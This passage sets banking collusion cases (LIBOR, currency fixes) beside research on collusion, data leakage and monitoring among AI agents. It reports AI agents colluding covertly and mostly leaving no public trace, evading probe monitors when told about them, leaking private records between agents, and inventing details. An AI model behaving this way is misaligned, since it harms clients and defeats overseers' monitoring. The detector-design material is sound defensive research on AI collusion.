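The defence argued that traders at different banks were mainly buyers and sellers dealing with one another, not competitors. The lawyers said that US law allows criminal price-fixing charges only for agreements between competitors, and that mixed relationships are treated more leniently, in civil cases. The defence also said that the traders were exchanging ordinary market information, and not always honestly. Matthew Gardiner, the prosecution's main witness, agreed that traders played "fix poker", sharing some information but holding a little back.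 This is weaker evidence against collusion than the defence suggested, because people who agree to rig a price can still cheat each other.

The size of the market was also in dispute. Feldman and Gidley calculate that even a $1 billion position would be only 0.05% of a $2 trillion daily market, but as the RBS example shows, a whole day is the wrong comparison for a benchmark set in about a minute. The defence argued more convincingly that the traders could not see their own market share at the time and that much trading took place elsewhere.

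Because the traders worked in London, prosecutors also had to show that the traders' conduct was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States. The traders typically did not know who or where the final customers were. The jury could therefore have acquitted them even if it believed they had coordinated their trading.

### Whether a LIBOR submission was false

A New York jury had also convicted former Deutsche Bank employees Matthew Connolly and Gavin Black of wire fraud and conspiracy. Both had asked colleagues to submit LIBOR rates that suited the bank's derivatives. The Second Circuit reversed the convictions in *USA v. Connolly* in January 2022.

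Nobody disputed that the men had made the requests. In November 2005, for example, Connolly told a submitter that his desk "would prefer it higher", because it was due to receive one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion. The submitter raised the bank's figure from 4.29% to 4.295% and told Connolly. The published rate was 4.29063% instead of 4.29%, a difference worth about $7,800 on that sum over a month.

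Three former colleagues testified for the prosecution that they had known the practice was wrong, but none of them said that Deutsche Bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted. LIBOR's instructions defined a submission as the rate at which a bank "could borrow funds". The court ruled that a submission at such a rate was not false, whatever the motive for choosing it, and that without a false or misleading statement there was no fraud.

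The evidence did not support the prosecutors' argument that a spreadsheet gave one correct rate each day and that the traders' requests led the bank to submit a different one. The main submitter adjusted the spreadsheet by hand even on days without requests, and sometimes used brokers' estimates instead. Loans of different sizes could also carry different interest rates.

The court's treatment of one request shows why comparison days matter. On Sunday 12 August 2007, Connolly asked for one-month LIBOR to be "as low as possible" over the next few days. On Monday the bank submitted 5.55%, five basis points below any other bank, but it had submitted the same rate on the previous business day, when there was no evidence of a request. On Wednesday it submitted 5.53% after expecting 5.57%, but all 16 banks submitted lower rates that day than on Monday. Proving that the submissions were false would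 have required evidence of the rate at which the bank could borrow.

British courts overturned convictions for a different reason. Juries had convicted two traders of conspiracy to defraud, Tom Hayes in 2015 over LIBOR and Carlo Palombo in 2019 over EURIBOR. Hayes admitted trying to influence submitters to help his trading, but said he wanted only figures within the range of rates at which the bank could genuinely borrow. The judge told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine.

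The UK Supreme Court held in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) that this was a mistake. A submission was an opinion, so it was false only if the submitter did not really hold that opinion. The jury had to decide whether that was so. Jurors could have treated the trading motive as evidence of dishonesty, but the judge could not require them to. The court found the same basic error in Palombo's trial.

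The UK Supreme Court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted the men, but the American court found too little evidence of falsity for any jury to convict Connolly and Black. Neither court accepted that a selfish motive automatically made a submission false.

Britain's Serious Fraud Office decided against retrying Hayes and Palombo, partly because they had already served prison sentences. Updates to its *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) report that the Court of Appeal overturned five more trial convictions on 7 October 2026. Two days later the court overturned the conviction of Christian Bittar, who had pleaded guilty. The prosecutor had opposed Bittar's appeal but not the other five. By then, courts had overturned eight of the nine convictions from its investigation. None of these rulings concerned the regulators' fines on the banks.

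### What a reviewer must establish

These cases suggest four things for a reviewer to establish before calling an exchange collusion.

| To establish | Evidence about traders | Evidence about AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Chats and calls | Messages, and logs showing who read a shared file |
| Agreement | A reply accepting a proposal, or a pattern of returned favours | An explicit acceptance, or private notes about a plan |
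| Action on the agreement | Trades that differ from those on comparable days | A replay in which removing the message changes the action |
| No legitimate reason | Trading beyond what client orders required | Behaviour that the agent's task and public information do not explain |

The law may require more or less than the table lists. In a domestic US price-fixing case, prosecutors usually do not have to show any effect on the market. Fraud requires deception, which is not in the table.

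The Barclays example from the FCA shows how evidence can accumulate over a day. At 10:06am the bank's trader told Firms A and B about an order to buy $150 million at the fix. This message establishes contact, and the FCA considered the disclosure improper. At 12:45pm Firm A said its own buying order had grown. Barclays answered "if we find thats the way ofg it…then game on", and Firm B wrote "COME ON!!!!!". This looks like a proposal to act together if their orders lined up, though a defence lawyer might call it banter. Barclays then traded to build up its order before the fix, which makes that explanation harder to believe. A reviewer with only the 10:06am message could report a leak of information but not collusion.

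How certain a reviewer needs to be depends on what the bank will do next. The bank can pause an AI agent on fairly weak evidence if someone else can look after the agent's open orders, and it can restart the agent the next day. Accusing an employee or another firm requires much stronger evidence. The bank can also act without finding an agreement. If two of its agents keep prices high merely by watching each other, it can change their instructions.

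### Near-perfect scores for probes

Agreement is often the hardest of the four to establish because it depends on what people intended. With AI agents, researchers have tried to find signs of intention inside the model using probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text.

In April 2026, *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for probes that detect collusion. The researchers train a probe on simulated committees in which some agents are told to collude, using 50 scenarios from 17 fields. They then apply it without retraining to other tasks, including sabotaged code reviews and the card game in which language-model monitors given only general instructions failed to detect collusion. On the card game, the best method scored an AUROC between 0.99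 and 1.00 for each of four models.

The method scores each agent, then combines the scores into one for the whole group. Combining them is difficult because nobody knows in advance how many agents might be colluding. Among five agents, there are 26 possible groups of two or more. A rule designed to catch one very suspicious agent may miss three mildly suspicious ones. No single rule was best across the paper's tests, and its theoretical analysis gives reasons to doubt that such a rule exists.

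A later study, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, adapted a rule that does not need to know the number of colluders. For every possible group C, it compares the average score inside the group with the average outside it:

S(C) = (average inside C − average outside C) / √(1/number inside + 1/number outside)

Suppose five agents score 2.4, 2.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The highest-scoring agent alone gives S = 1.54, the top two give 2.25 and the top three give 1.59. The rule therefore selects the top two as suspects.

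In simulations from a separate study, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Probes could be especially useful in such cases, but the NARCBench paper found that probes trained on instructed collusion carried over only partly to collusion that nobody had instructed.

### Agents that refused to collude

Every colluder in NARCBench's own tasks had an instruction to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting the instruction. In November 2026, *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tested this by adding agents that received the instruction but refused to follow it.

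The main experiment used committees of three to eight agents, all copies of Qwen3-14B. Each committee discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and the colluders' preferred one. Colluders received a private instruction and, if there were at least two of them, a private channel. Refusers received the same instruction and invitation, plus a sentence saying they had decided not to take part. They refused in 681 of their 706 private replies.

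The researchers retrained NARCBench's published probe on their own data, but it distinguished colluders from refusers about as well as guessing would (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt another published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

They then trained a new probe with refusers included among the innocent examples. It separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but it could have been detecting the extra sentence in the refusers' prompts. To check, the researchers removed the instruction and the private conversation from the model's input and scored the same messages again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. In repeats with a code-review task and with two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may have occurred because removing the text gave the probe an unfamiliar kind of input.

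Another comparison avoids that problem. In some cases, the colluders had the full instruction but made no private deal and did not vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these cases, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted. A flag from a monitor like this is better evidence of contact than of agreement. On a trading floor, such a monitor might flag someone for receiving a rival's proposal, whether or not they accepted it.

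To look for the decision itself, the researchers instructed agents to collude but told them "whether you go along is your decision". By a broad definition, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. Both groups received the instruction, so a probe trained on their choices could not rely on it. After the researchers removed the instruction, the probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations seem to contain some trace of the decision.

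That trace is too weak for a reliable alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 19% of collusion attempts, and adding more kinds of innocent behaviour to its training raised this to 45%. Training it on more agents that had joined the collusion did not help. Its worst false alarms came from honest agents coordinating in private, which suggests that it partly detects agreement of any kind.

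Reading the public discussion would not have been enough to detect collusion reliably. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Most of these attempts failed, and they made up only 19% of the successful ones. The best monitor the researchers could build from labels showing which option each public message supported caught only 5% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probe that mostly detected the instruction caught 86%. A monitor with access to the private channel would have had much more to read.

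### Checks for any collusion monitor

The study turns its findings into a list of checks. They apply to monitors that read text as well as to probes.

| Check | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Score cases before the outcome, including failed attempts | The monitor recognises the result, not the collusion |
| Include agents that received the instruction and refused | It detects who received the instruction |
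| Remove the instruction and test again | It reads the instruction or the note about refusing |
| Compare agents that had the same prompt but chose differently | It reads the prompt, not the choice |
| Try a simple classifier that sees only features such as message length and speaking order | The test has an easy shortcut |
| Measure how much evidence the public messages contain | A text monitor gets the blame for missing things nobody wrote |
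| Test agents whose goal comes from training | The monitor works only when there is an instruction |
| Report recall at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, using enough innocent cases | A high AUROC hides a useless alarm |
| Reset the threshold for new wordings and tasks | The real false-alarm rate is higher than the promised one |

One shortcut, a rule that flagged any vote for the target, had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but found nothing before it. Another was a classifier that saw only message length, speaking order, the number of messages and the size of the committee. It separated colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883, but its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.542.

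The researchers used nearly 3,900 innocent episodes to measure recall at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, which still gave them only about four false alarms to count. Moving a threshold between tasks also raised the false-alarm rate, from 1% on the task it was set for to 2.5% or 4.0% on the other, depending on the direction of the move.

A bank could use the same checks on its chat monitor. The bank should hide from the monitor anything traders wrote after four o'clock, because congratulations on a successful fix would reveal the answer. The test should also include messages from traders who turned down a rival's suggestion.

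The researchers also tried telling agents about the monitor. In this test, which used a different rule for combining scores, the probe's recall fell from 0.87 to 0.71 when they warned all agents, and to 0.55 when they also instructed colluders to evade the monitor. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. The study did not test agents trained to evade a probe, which might be harder to catch.

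### Goals trained into the model

The results were more encouraging when the collusive goal came from training instead of a prompt. The researchers trained one version of the model on the replies of colluders who had acted, with the instruction removed from the input, and another on the replies of honest coordinators. All the agents received the same honest prompt in ten new scenarios. In a pilot, agents using the first version voted for the target 96% of the time, while those using the second never did.

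The instruction-reading probe separated the two versions with an AUROC of 0.995, although there was no instruction to detect. The probe trained on free choices scored 0.928. On messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target, the probes still scored 0.991 and 0.891, respectively. A word-based classifier trained on the public messages from the same episodes scored 0.807.

Setting a usable threshold was harder. At the threshold carried over from the main experiment, the instruction-reading probe flagged every group with colluders. It also flagged 21% of groups using the honest version and 28% of those using the original model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. An operator can reset a threshold using honest conversations from the new system and doesn't need examples of collusion.

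The researchers think the probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. Another experiment fits this view. When the researchers erased the pattern the probe detects from colluders' activations, the colluders' success rate fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random pattern did not reduce it. But the test of trained-in goals was small, and the probes may have detected traces of the colluders' writing style that the training left in the model.

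### Who answers for a finding

A finding about a trader identifies a person, but a finding about an AI agent should identify the particular run, with its prompt, memory and tools. The model's name is not enough, because many copies may be running at once. In the committee experiments, saying that Qwen3-14B had colluded would not have distinguished the colluding agents from the honest ones, which were also Qwen3-14B.

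Before the vote, the rule for comparing groups correctly identified all the colluders and no one else, but mostly by detecting which agents held the instruction. In the free-choice test, agents that refused to join also scored well above normal, though below those that joined. If a probe flags an agent, an operator should therefore treat that as a lead and check the messages and actions.

The study's two kinds of experiment also suggest how to trace the cause. In the main experiment, the agents shared the same trained model, but only some had the instruction. In the test of trained-in goals, the prompts were equally honest, but the trained versions differed. An investigator could make similar swaps, first running the suspect's prompt on a standard copy of the model, then running the suspect's version with a neutral prompt. If only the first test reproduces the behaviour, the bank needs to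 find out who wrote the prompt, which could include text that an outsider slipped into a document the agent read. If only the second does, the bank needs to ask whoever trained that version. Sometimes the behaviour will need both the prompt and the trained version, and responsibility may then be shared.

When a supplier updates a model, evidence against the old version may be of little use in judging the new one. The researchers trained separate probes for different models, so a bank may need to retrain its probe after an update, and should at least check the threshold. The bank should still be responsible for what happened before the update. The FCA fined Barclays in 2015 for control failures between 2008 and 2013, even though the bank had made improvements by then.

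Agents at different firms are harder to judge because these probes need access to every agent's activations, which a bank can't get from closed models it reaches only through a supplier's interface. Even with an open model, a bank could usually examine only its own agents. It might establish that its agent proposed a price of $95, but not whether a rival's agent then charged $95 because of the proposal or independently. The bank can still report the proposal and let a regulator decide whether there was an agreement.

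Criminal cases such as Hayes's depend on what a person honestly believed, and no probe can yet reliably establish anything comparable about an agent. The FCA's case against Barclays is a more practical model because it depended on whether the bank had taken reasonable care. But under this approach, the regulator would have no reason to fine a bank that had taken reasonable care, even if its agents colluded and clients lost money.

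## Limiting access to sensitive data and rewarding reports

Detecting collusion after it happens is slow, and proving it is harder. Banks and regulators have also tried to prevent it by restricting what traders know and may pass on, redesigning the benchmarks, and rewarding people who confess or report others. Operators of AI agents could copy all these measures, but researchers have tested only some.

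### Client orders and the currency chat rooms

The currency traders could collude because they knew their clients' orders and could tell rivals about them. The FCA quotes an RBS trader who called one chat group "a 3 way relationship built on immense trust" and thanked a trader at another bank for revealing an order because it "helped me go early".

Traders also exposed individual clients by telling rivals the rate at which a client's stop-loss order would take effect. One at RBS asked a trader elsewhere to push the market to that rate: "HIT IT … I'm out of bullets haha". These schemes depended on clients' information, so the scandal was as much a failure of confidentiality as of trading conduct.

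The industry's codes already called confidentiality "essential for the preservation of a reputable and efficient market place". Barclays also had policies on confidential information, but the FCA found they gave no specific guidance on how confidentiality issues might arise in currency trading.

### Why information barriers leak

A bank advising on a takeover separates its advisers from the people who trade the companies' shares. It may put the two groups on different floors, block each group from the other's files, and require anyone who needs to cross the barrier to get permission from compliance.

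Limiting access works best when the people kept out do not need the information. The trader who fills a client's order has to know its size, and a barrier around the desk does not stop that trader from typing it into a chat room with other banks.

Barriers inside a bank also weaken when two desks have to deal with each other. Barclays' currency options traders managed some of their risk through the desks that handled ordinary currency trades, and the FCA pointed out that the options traders could benefit from information about large client orders. In its 2013 risk assessment, the bank noted that options traders might try to get traders on those desks to influence prices. Barclays issued guidance on one type of option in March 2013 but had no controls to check whether anyone followed it.

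Information can also cross a barrier without anyone disclosing it. A seller who lowers an offer from $100 to $97, then $96, then $95.50 has probably revealed a limit of about $95. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) examines the same problem in AI agents, whose opponents can infer a private limit from the agents' offers even when encryption protects it. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, adding randomness to the offers made these inferences 43% to 50% less accurate, and about 90% of the negotiations still succeeded.

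Traders cannot forget an order once they have seen it, but an operator can start a fresh copy of an AI agent for each job, give it only the data it needs, and delete its memory afterwards. Suppose one client wants to sell £200 million at the fix and another wants to buy £150 million. An ordinary program can match the two orders and tell an agent only to sell the remaining £50 million. The agent then can't leak either client's name or full order, but it also can't prepare for one of them cancelling.

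### Benchmarks that cost more to move

Regulators also tried to make benchmarks harder to move, which would make a leaked order less valuable. In February 2015, WM Reuters widened the window for setting major currencies' rates from one minute to five, after a recommendation from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities. In the earlier RBS example, the bank sold £182 million in sixty seconds, about 32% of the sales on one platform. If total sales were three times as high in a five-minute window, the bank would have to sell about £550 million to reach the same share, and other traders would have longer to notice and respond.

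But RBS sold almost as much in the nine minutes before the window opened, and a price that falls before the window can stay down. Banks had already restricted chat rooms and paid large fines by the time the window was lengthened, so it is hard to tell how much the longer window contributed to any drop in suspicious price movements.

Regulators replaced LIBOR altogether. The last panel of banks stopped submitting dollar rates in June 2023. The main successor for dollars is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the median interest rate on actual overnight loans backed by US government bonds, weighted by loan size. These loans total more than $1 trillion a day. Sterling contracts moved to SONIA, which also uses actual overnight loans. EURIBOR is still in use, but its method now relies more on real transactions.

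A bank that wants to shift SOFR has to make real loans at bad rates. If it lent $10 billion overnight at 0.1 percentage points below the market rate, it would lose about $28,000 in interest. Those loans would make up at most 1% of the total, so the median would probably barely move.

Many contracts also use SOFR's average over several months. Changing one day's rate by a basis point moves a three-month average by only about a ninetieth of a basis point. On $80 billion of contracts, that is worth about $22,000, compared with $250,000 for a one-basis-point change in a single bank's LIBOR submission.

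The high volume and long averaging period matter as much as the use of real trades, since the 4pm fix used real trades too. An operator whose AI agents set a shared figure, such as an internal price, could likewise calculate it from many completed deals over several weeks instead of asking each agent for an estimate.

### How often agents leak data to one another

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. One agent coordinated the work and the other carried it out. Each task came with private records and a list of the items the agents needed, and any other private item that appeared counted as a leak. Five models attempted the tasks, producing 4,979 usable runs.

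Private data leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs, into shared memory in 46.7%, and into messages between agents in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, data leaked inside the system but not into the output, so a reviewer who checked only the output would have missed it. In a healthcare system that the researchers audited, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then produced a harmless appointment confirmation.

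These rates are only a rough guide. The definition is strict because it counts unnecessary sharing between two agents of the same organisation. The models are also old, and their rates varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in messages in 28.1% of runs and Mistral Large in 96.2%.

A smaller test on four popular agent frameworks found leaks in only 28% to 35% of cases. The researchers attribute the difference to the attacks included in the main test. But the main test's leak rate was 69.3% even in tasks without an attack, so something else, perhaps the choice of tasks, must explain much of the difference.

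*PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and gave them explicit privacy rules. In 100 scenarios, two agents with different owners had to produce something together, such as a schedule, without revealing certain facts. Pairs of GPT-5.1 agents followed all their privacy rules in 73% of scenarios, but followed them and completed the task in only 56%. Across all the models, about three-quarters of the worst privacy scores came in an agent's first three turns, so a reviewer with little time should start with those turns.

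Longer conversations carry a higher risk of leaks overall. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) used small and mid-sized open models to simulate conversations between two agents that each held one person's private information, for tasks such as negotiating with a landlord. Leakage was up to three times as high over six turns as over one.

The models that shared more of what a task required also leaked more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct shared about 46% of the necessary facts and leaked 4.7% of the private facts it should have withheld. Llama-3.1-8B shared about 25% and leaked 0.8%.

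*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, found no benchmark that follows data through a whole system. An agent could pass separate tests of its database use and its memory but still leak a client's order by reading it in a database, saving it to memory and later forwarding it to another agent.

### Restricting what agents can say

Telling agents to protect privacy does little to reduce leaks in their internal messages. In one set of tasks, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that the instruction reduced leaks in final outputs from 48% to 19%, but internal leaks only from 31% to 29%. A filter on final outputs had no effect on internal leaks because it did not screen the agents' messages. When the researchers filtered messages and memory in another 120 tasks, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

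In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) replaced free text with structured messages. For travel bookings, they listed the permitted fields, such as room type and price per night. A language model converts an outside agent's message into those fields, and an ordinary program removes anything that doesn't fit. A second filter makes the user's data less precise before the assistant sees it, so a home address might become "departing from the Paris area".

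The researchers then had hostile outside agents try to extract private data from an assistant running GPT-5. These are the results for travel planning:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 88.5% |
| Less precise data | 29.3% |
| Structured messages | 20.7% |
| Both | 7.8% |

The assistants' travel plans were mostly as good as before, and sometimes better. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed about 87% of the required parts of a plan, down from about 91%.

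Structured messages would also make it harder to agree on prices openly. A seller that can send only a product, a quantity and a price can't write "let's both stay at $95". But the experiment paired a hostile agent with an honest one, so it didn't test two agents that both wanted to collude, and they could use the price itself as a signal. Structured messages also don't help when a permitted field contains the secret. A form showing only the currency, direction and size of a client's order would still have given RBS's chat partners the information they wanted.

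Clients with opposed interests, such as two companies bidding for the same target, should have separate agents with separate memories. No coordinating agent should be able to read both sets of files. Separate copies of the same model may still reason alike, which is one reason Idowu and colleagues recommend mixing models from different suppliers. They cite Keppo and colleagues, who found that using more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language models.

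Mixing models can also reduce performance. In *PAC-BENCH*, the agent that started the conversation influenced the result more than the one that answered. Pairs completed the task and protected privacy in 54% of scenarios on average when GPT-5.1 started, compared with 19% when Qwen-3-32B did. A bank that adds a weaker model for variety should therefore avoid having it start conversations.

### What secrecy costs

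Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, measured how much agents need to reveal to cooperate. Five assistants, each able to see only its own user's calendar, had to arrange a series of meetings. The researchers also ran simple programs that followed fixed rules about what to reveal:

| What the programs revealed | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|
| Nothing detectable by the researchers' measure | 46% |
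| Little more than replies to proposed times | 62% |
| The cost of using each time slot | 100% |

On the same tasks, seven language models arranged between 77% and 93% of their meetings.

Agents that withhold information can also divide work unfairly. Agents running GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned their own costs or constraints much less often than agents running other models (6.3% compared with 29.2%). When some appointments were more costly to move than others, they also divided the extra costs most unevenly. But agents running Llama 4 Maverick revealed the least in those tasks and divided the extra costs most evenly, so whether withholding information causes unfairness depends on which facts agents withhold.

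The results of Park and colleagues are also mixed. Privacy rules reduced the share of tasks completed from 82% to 71% for pairs started by GPT-5.1, but the share rose slightly for two weaker models. Agents also sometimes invented details when they could not reveal the real ones. These inventions accounted for 41% of the task failures the researchers sampled. On a trading desk, inventing an order size could do more damage than leaking the real one.

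Restrictions therefore do the least harm where agents have little reason to cooperate. Two clients bidding against each other lose nothing if their agents can't share information. But if two agents work for the same client, a filter that hides an order's size or deadline could easily cause an expensive mistake.

### Leniency and whistleblower awards

Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess and provide evidence escapes the fine, and later ones get smaller reductions. Each member then has to worry that another will confess first.

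In May 2019 the European Commission fined Barclays, RBS, Citigroup, JPMorgan and MUFG a total of €1.07 billion over two cartels that operated through currency chat rooms. UBS took part in both but avoided fines of about €285 million because it revealed them to the Commission. In December 2021 the Commission fined Barclays, RBS, HSBC and Credit Suisse a total of €344 million over a third chat room. UBS again received immunity and avoided a fine of about €94 million. The cases mainly concerned traders exchanging confidential information, which only occasionally led them to coordinate trades.

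Leniency did not prevent these cartels, one of which lasted about five years. UBS has said it began its internal review after the press reports of June 2013, so immunity probably helped the Commission prove the collusion more than it helped anyone discover it. Leniency also lets a guilty company avoid fines. UBS had already avoided one of about €2.5 billion in 2013 by revealing cartels involving yen LIBOR. Its immunity had limits, though, and the FCA still fined it over currency trading.

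Whistleblower awards go to individuals. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. In 2023 it awarded one person $279 million. In October 2021 the CFTC awarded nearly $200 million to an informant whom press reports linked to the LIBOR case against Deutsche Bank. The CFTC said the information had contributed to an investigation that was already open.

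Idowu and colleagues cite research suggesting that such rewards can bring in many more high-quality tips. The rewards also attract poor tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from just two people. Another objection is that awarding a percentage of the fine gives an employee a reason to wait until the misconduct, and the eventual fine, has grown. In 2014, British financial regulators decided against paying for information.

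### Agents that report other agents

Idowu and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI. The first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its records would escape punishment, and later reports would earn less. Other agents could be assigned to report collusion. Some would trade alongside the rest and earn a bounty for each confirmed report, others would only observe, and still others would disturb the market to see whether suspected coordination continued. Idowu and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and did not test these ideas.

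One of their examples, the "two stage price drop rule", comes from an early version of Banerjee's *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023). Suppose two sellers both charge $95. If one cuts its price, it earns an extra $20 at first but loses $50 when the other retaliates, so neither cuts. Under the rule, the platform compensates the seller that cut its price for the $50, but only if the other retaliates, which makes cutting worthwhile. Because both sellers can predict this, the high price should collapse without the platform paying anything.

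The rule needs only price data, so in principle it could work against programs that collude without any concept of an agreement. Rewards for reporting would not work on these programs, because they would be unaware of any collusion to report. But a platform applying the rule might mistake a price cut made because costs had fallen for a break with a cartel. Two sellers could also stage a price war to collect the compensation.

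The May 2026 version of Banerjee's paper tests a related mechanism. Buyers commit in advance to buy from a seller that cuts its price far enough, so the seller keeps some customers while its rival retaliates. Banerjee trained pairs of deep-learning programs in a simulated market taken from Calvano's experiments, with 100 runs per condition. Prices settled 11.75% above the competitive level without the mechanism and 6.23% above it with the mechanism. The mechanism therefore removed about 47% of the excess, or 36% when the sellers had different costs. The programs learned from scratch with the mechanism in place, so the results don't show how language models would react to it.

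Researchers have also tested payments for reports. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which every agent pays a deposit when it joins, and this money can fund rewards for agents that report collusion. An agent must pay another deposit to make a report, and loses it if the report is false. Encryption hides the reporting agent's identity to prevent retaliation. In simulations and in tests with physical agents, the system performed about as well as one without collusion. However, the design assumes that agents are independent and act to increase their own rewards. A deposit may not affect the behavior of a language model working for a bank unless its instructions tell it to take deposits into account.

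The size of the deposit also matters. If a correct report earns R and a false one costs D, an agent that is right with probability p gains on average by reporting when

p > D / (R + D)

The agent should report whenever it is more than 50% sure if the deposit equals the reward, but only when it is more than 90% sure if the deposit is nine times the reward. A large deposit discourages false accusations, but it also discourages agents from reporting weak suspicions that might reveal a scheme when combined. Someone still has to check each report, and Idowu and colleagues warn that an agent may offer only a summary or a probability. An operator could avoid some of this difficulty by rewarding only reports that cite particular messages or actions in the log.

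Punishments and rewards also depend on agents keeping the same identity. An operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start a copy with a clean one, or alter the model slightly and call it new. Idowu and colleagues leave open how much an agent has to change before it counts as a different one. A platform could attach the deposit and the record to the company that runs the agent, since a company is harder to replace. But the company would then lose money whenever one of its agents reported another of its agents, giving it a reason to discourage reports, so this scheme would work better when the agents belong to different companies.

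Agents could also exploit the rewards by taking turns to collude and confess. If they are all copies of one model, they might never race to confess, because each may expect the others to stay silent too.

Penalising high prices does not require a confession. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which learning programs were penalised for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty increased. In a real market, though, the same penalty would also punish honest sellers whose costs were higher than their rivals'.

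Strict limits on communication can also make reporting harder. If agents can send each other only prices and quantities, an agent that receives a suspicious offer may have no way to tell anyone. Its operator should give it a separate channel that other agents can't read, so that it can report the offer to a human reviewer or monitor.
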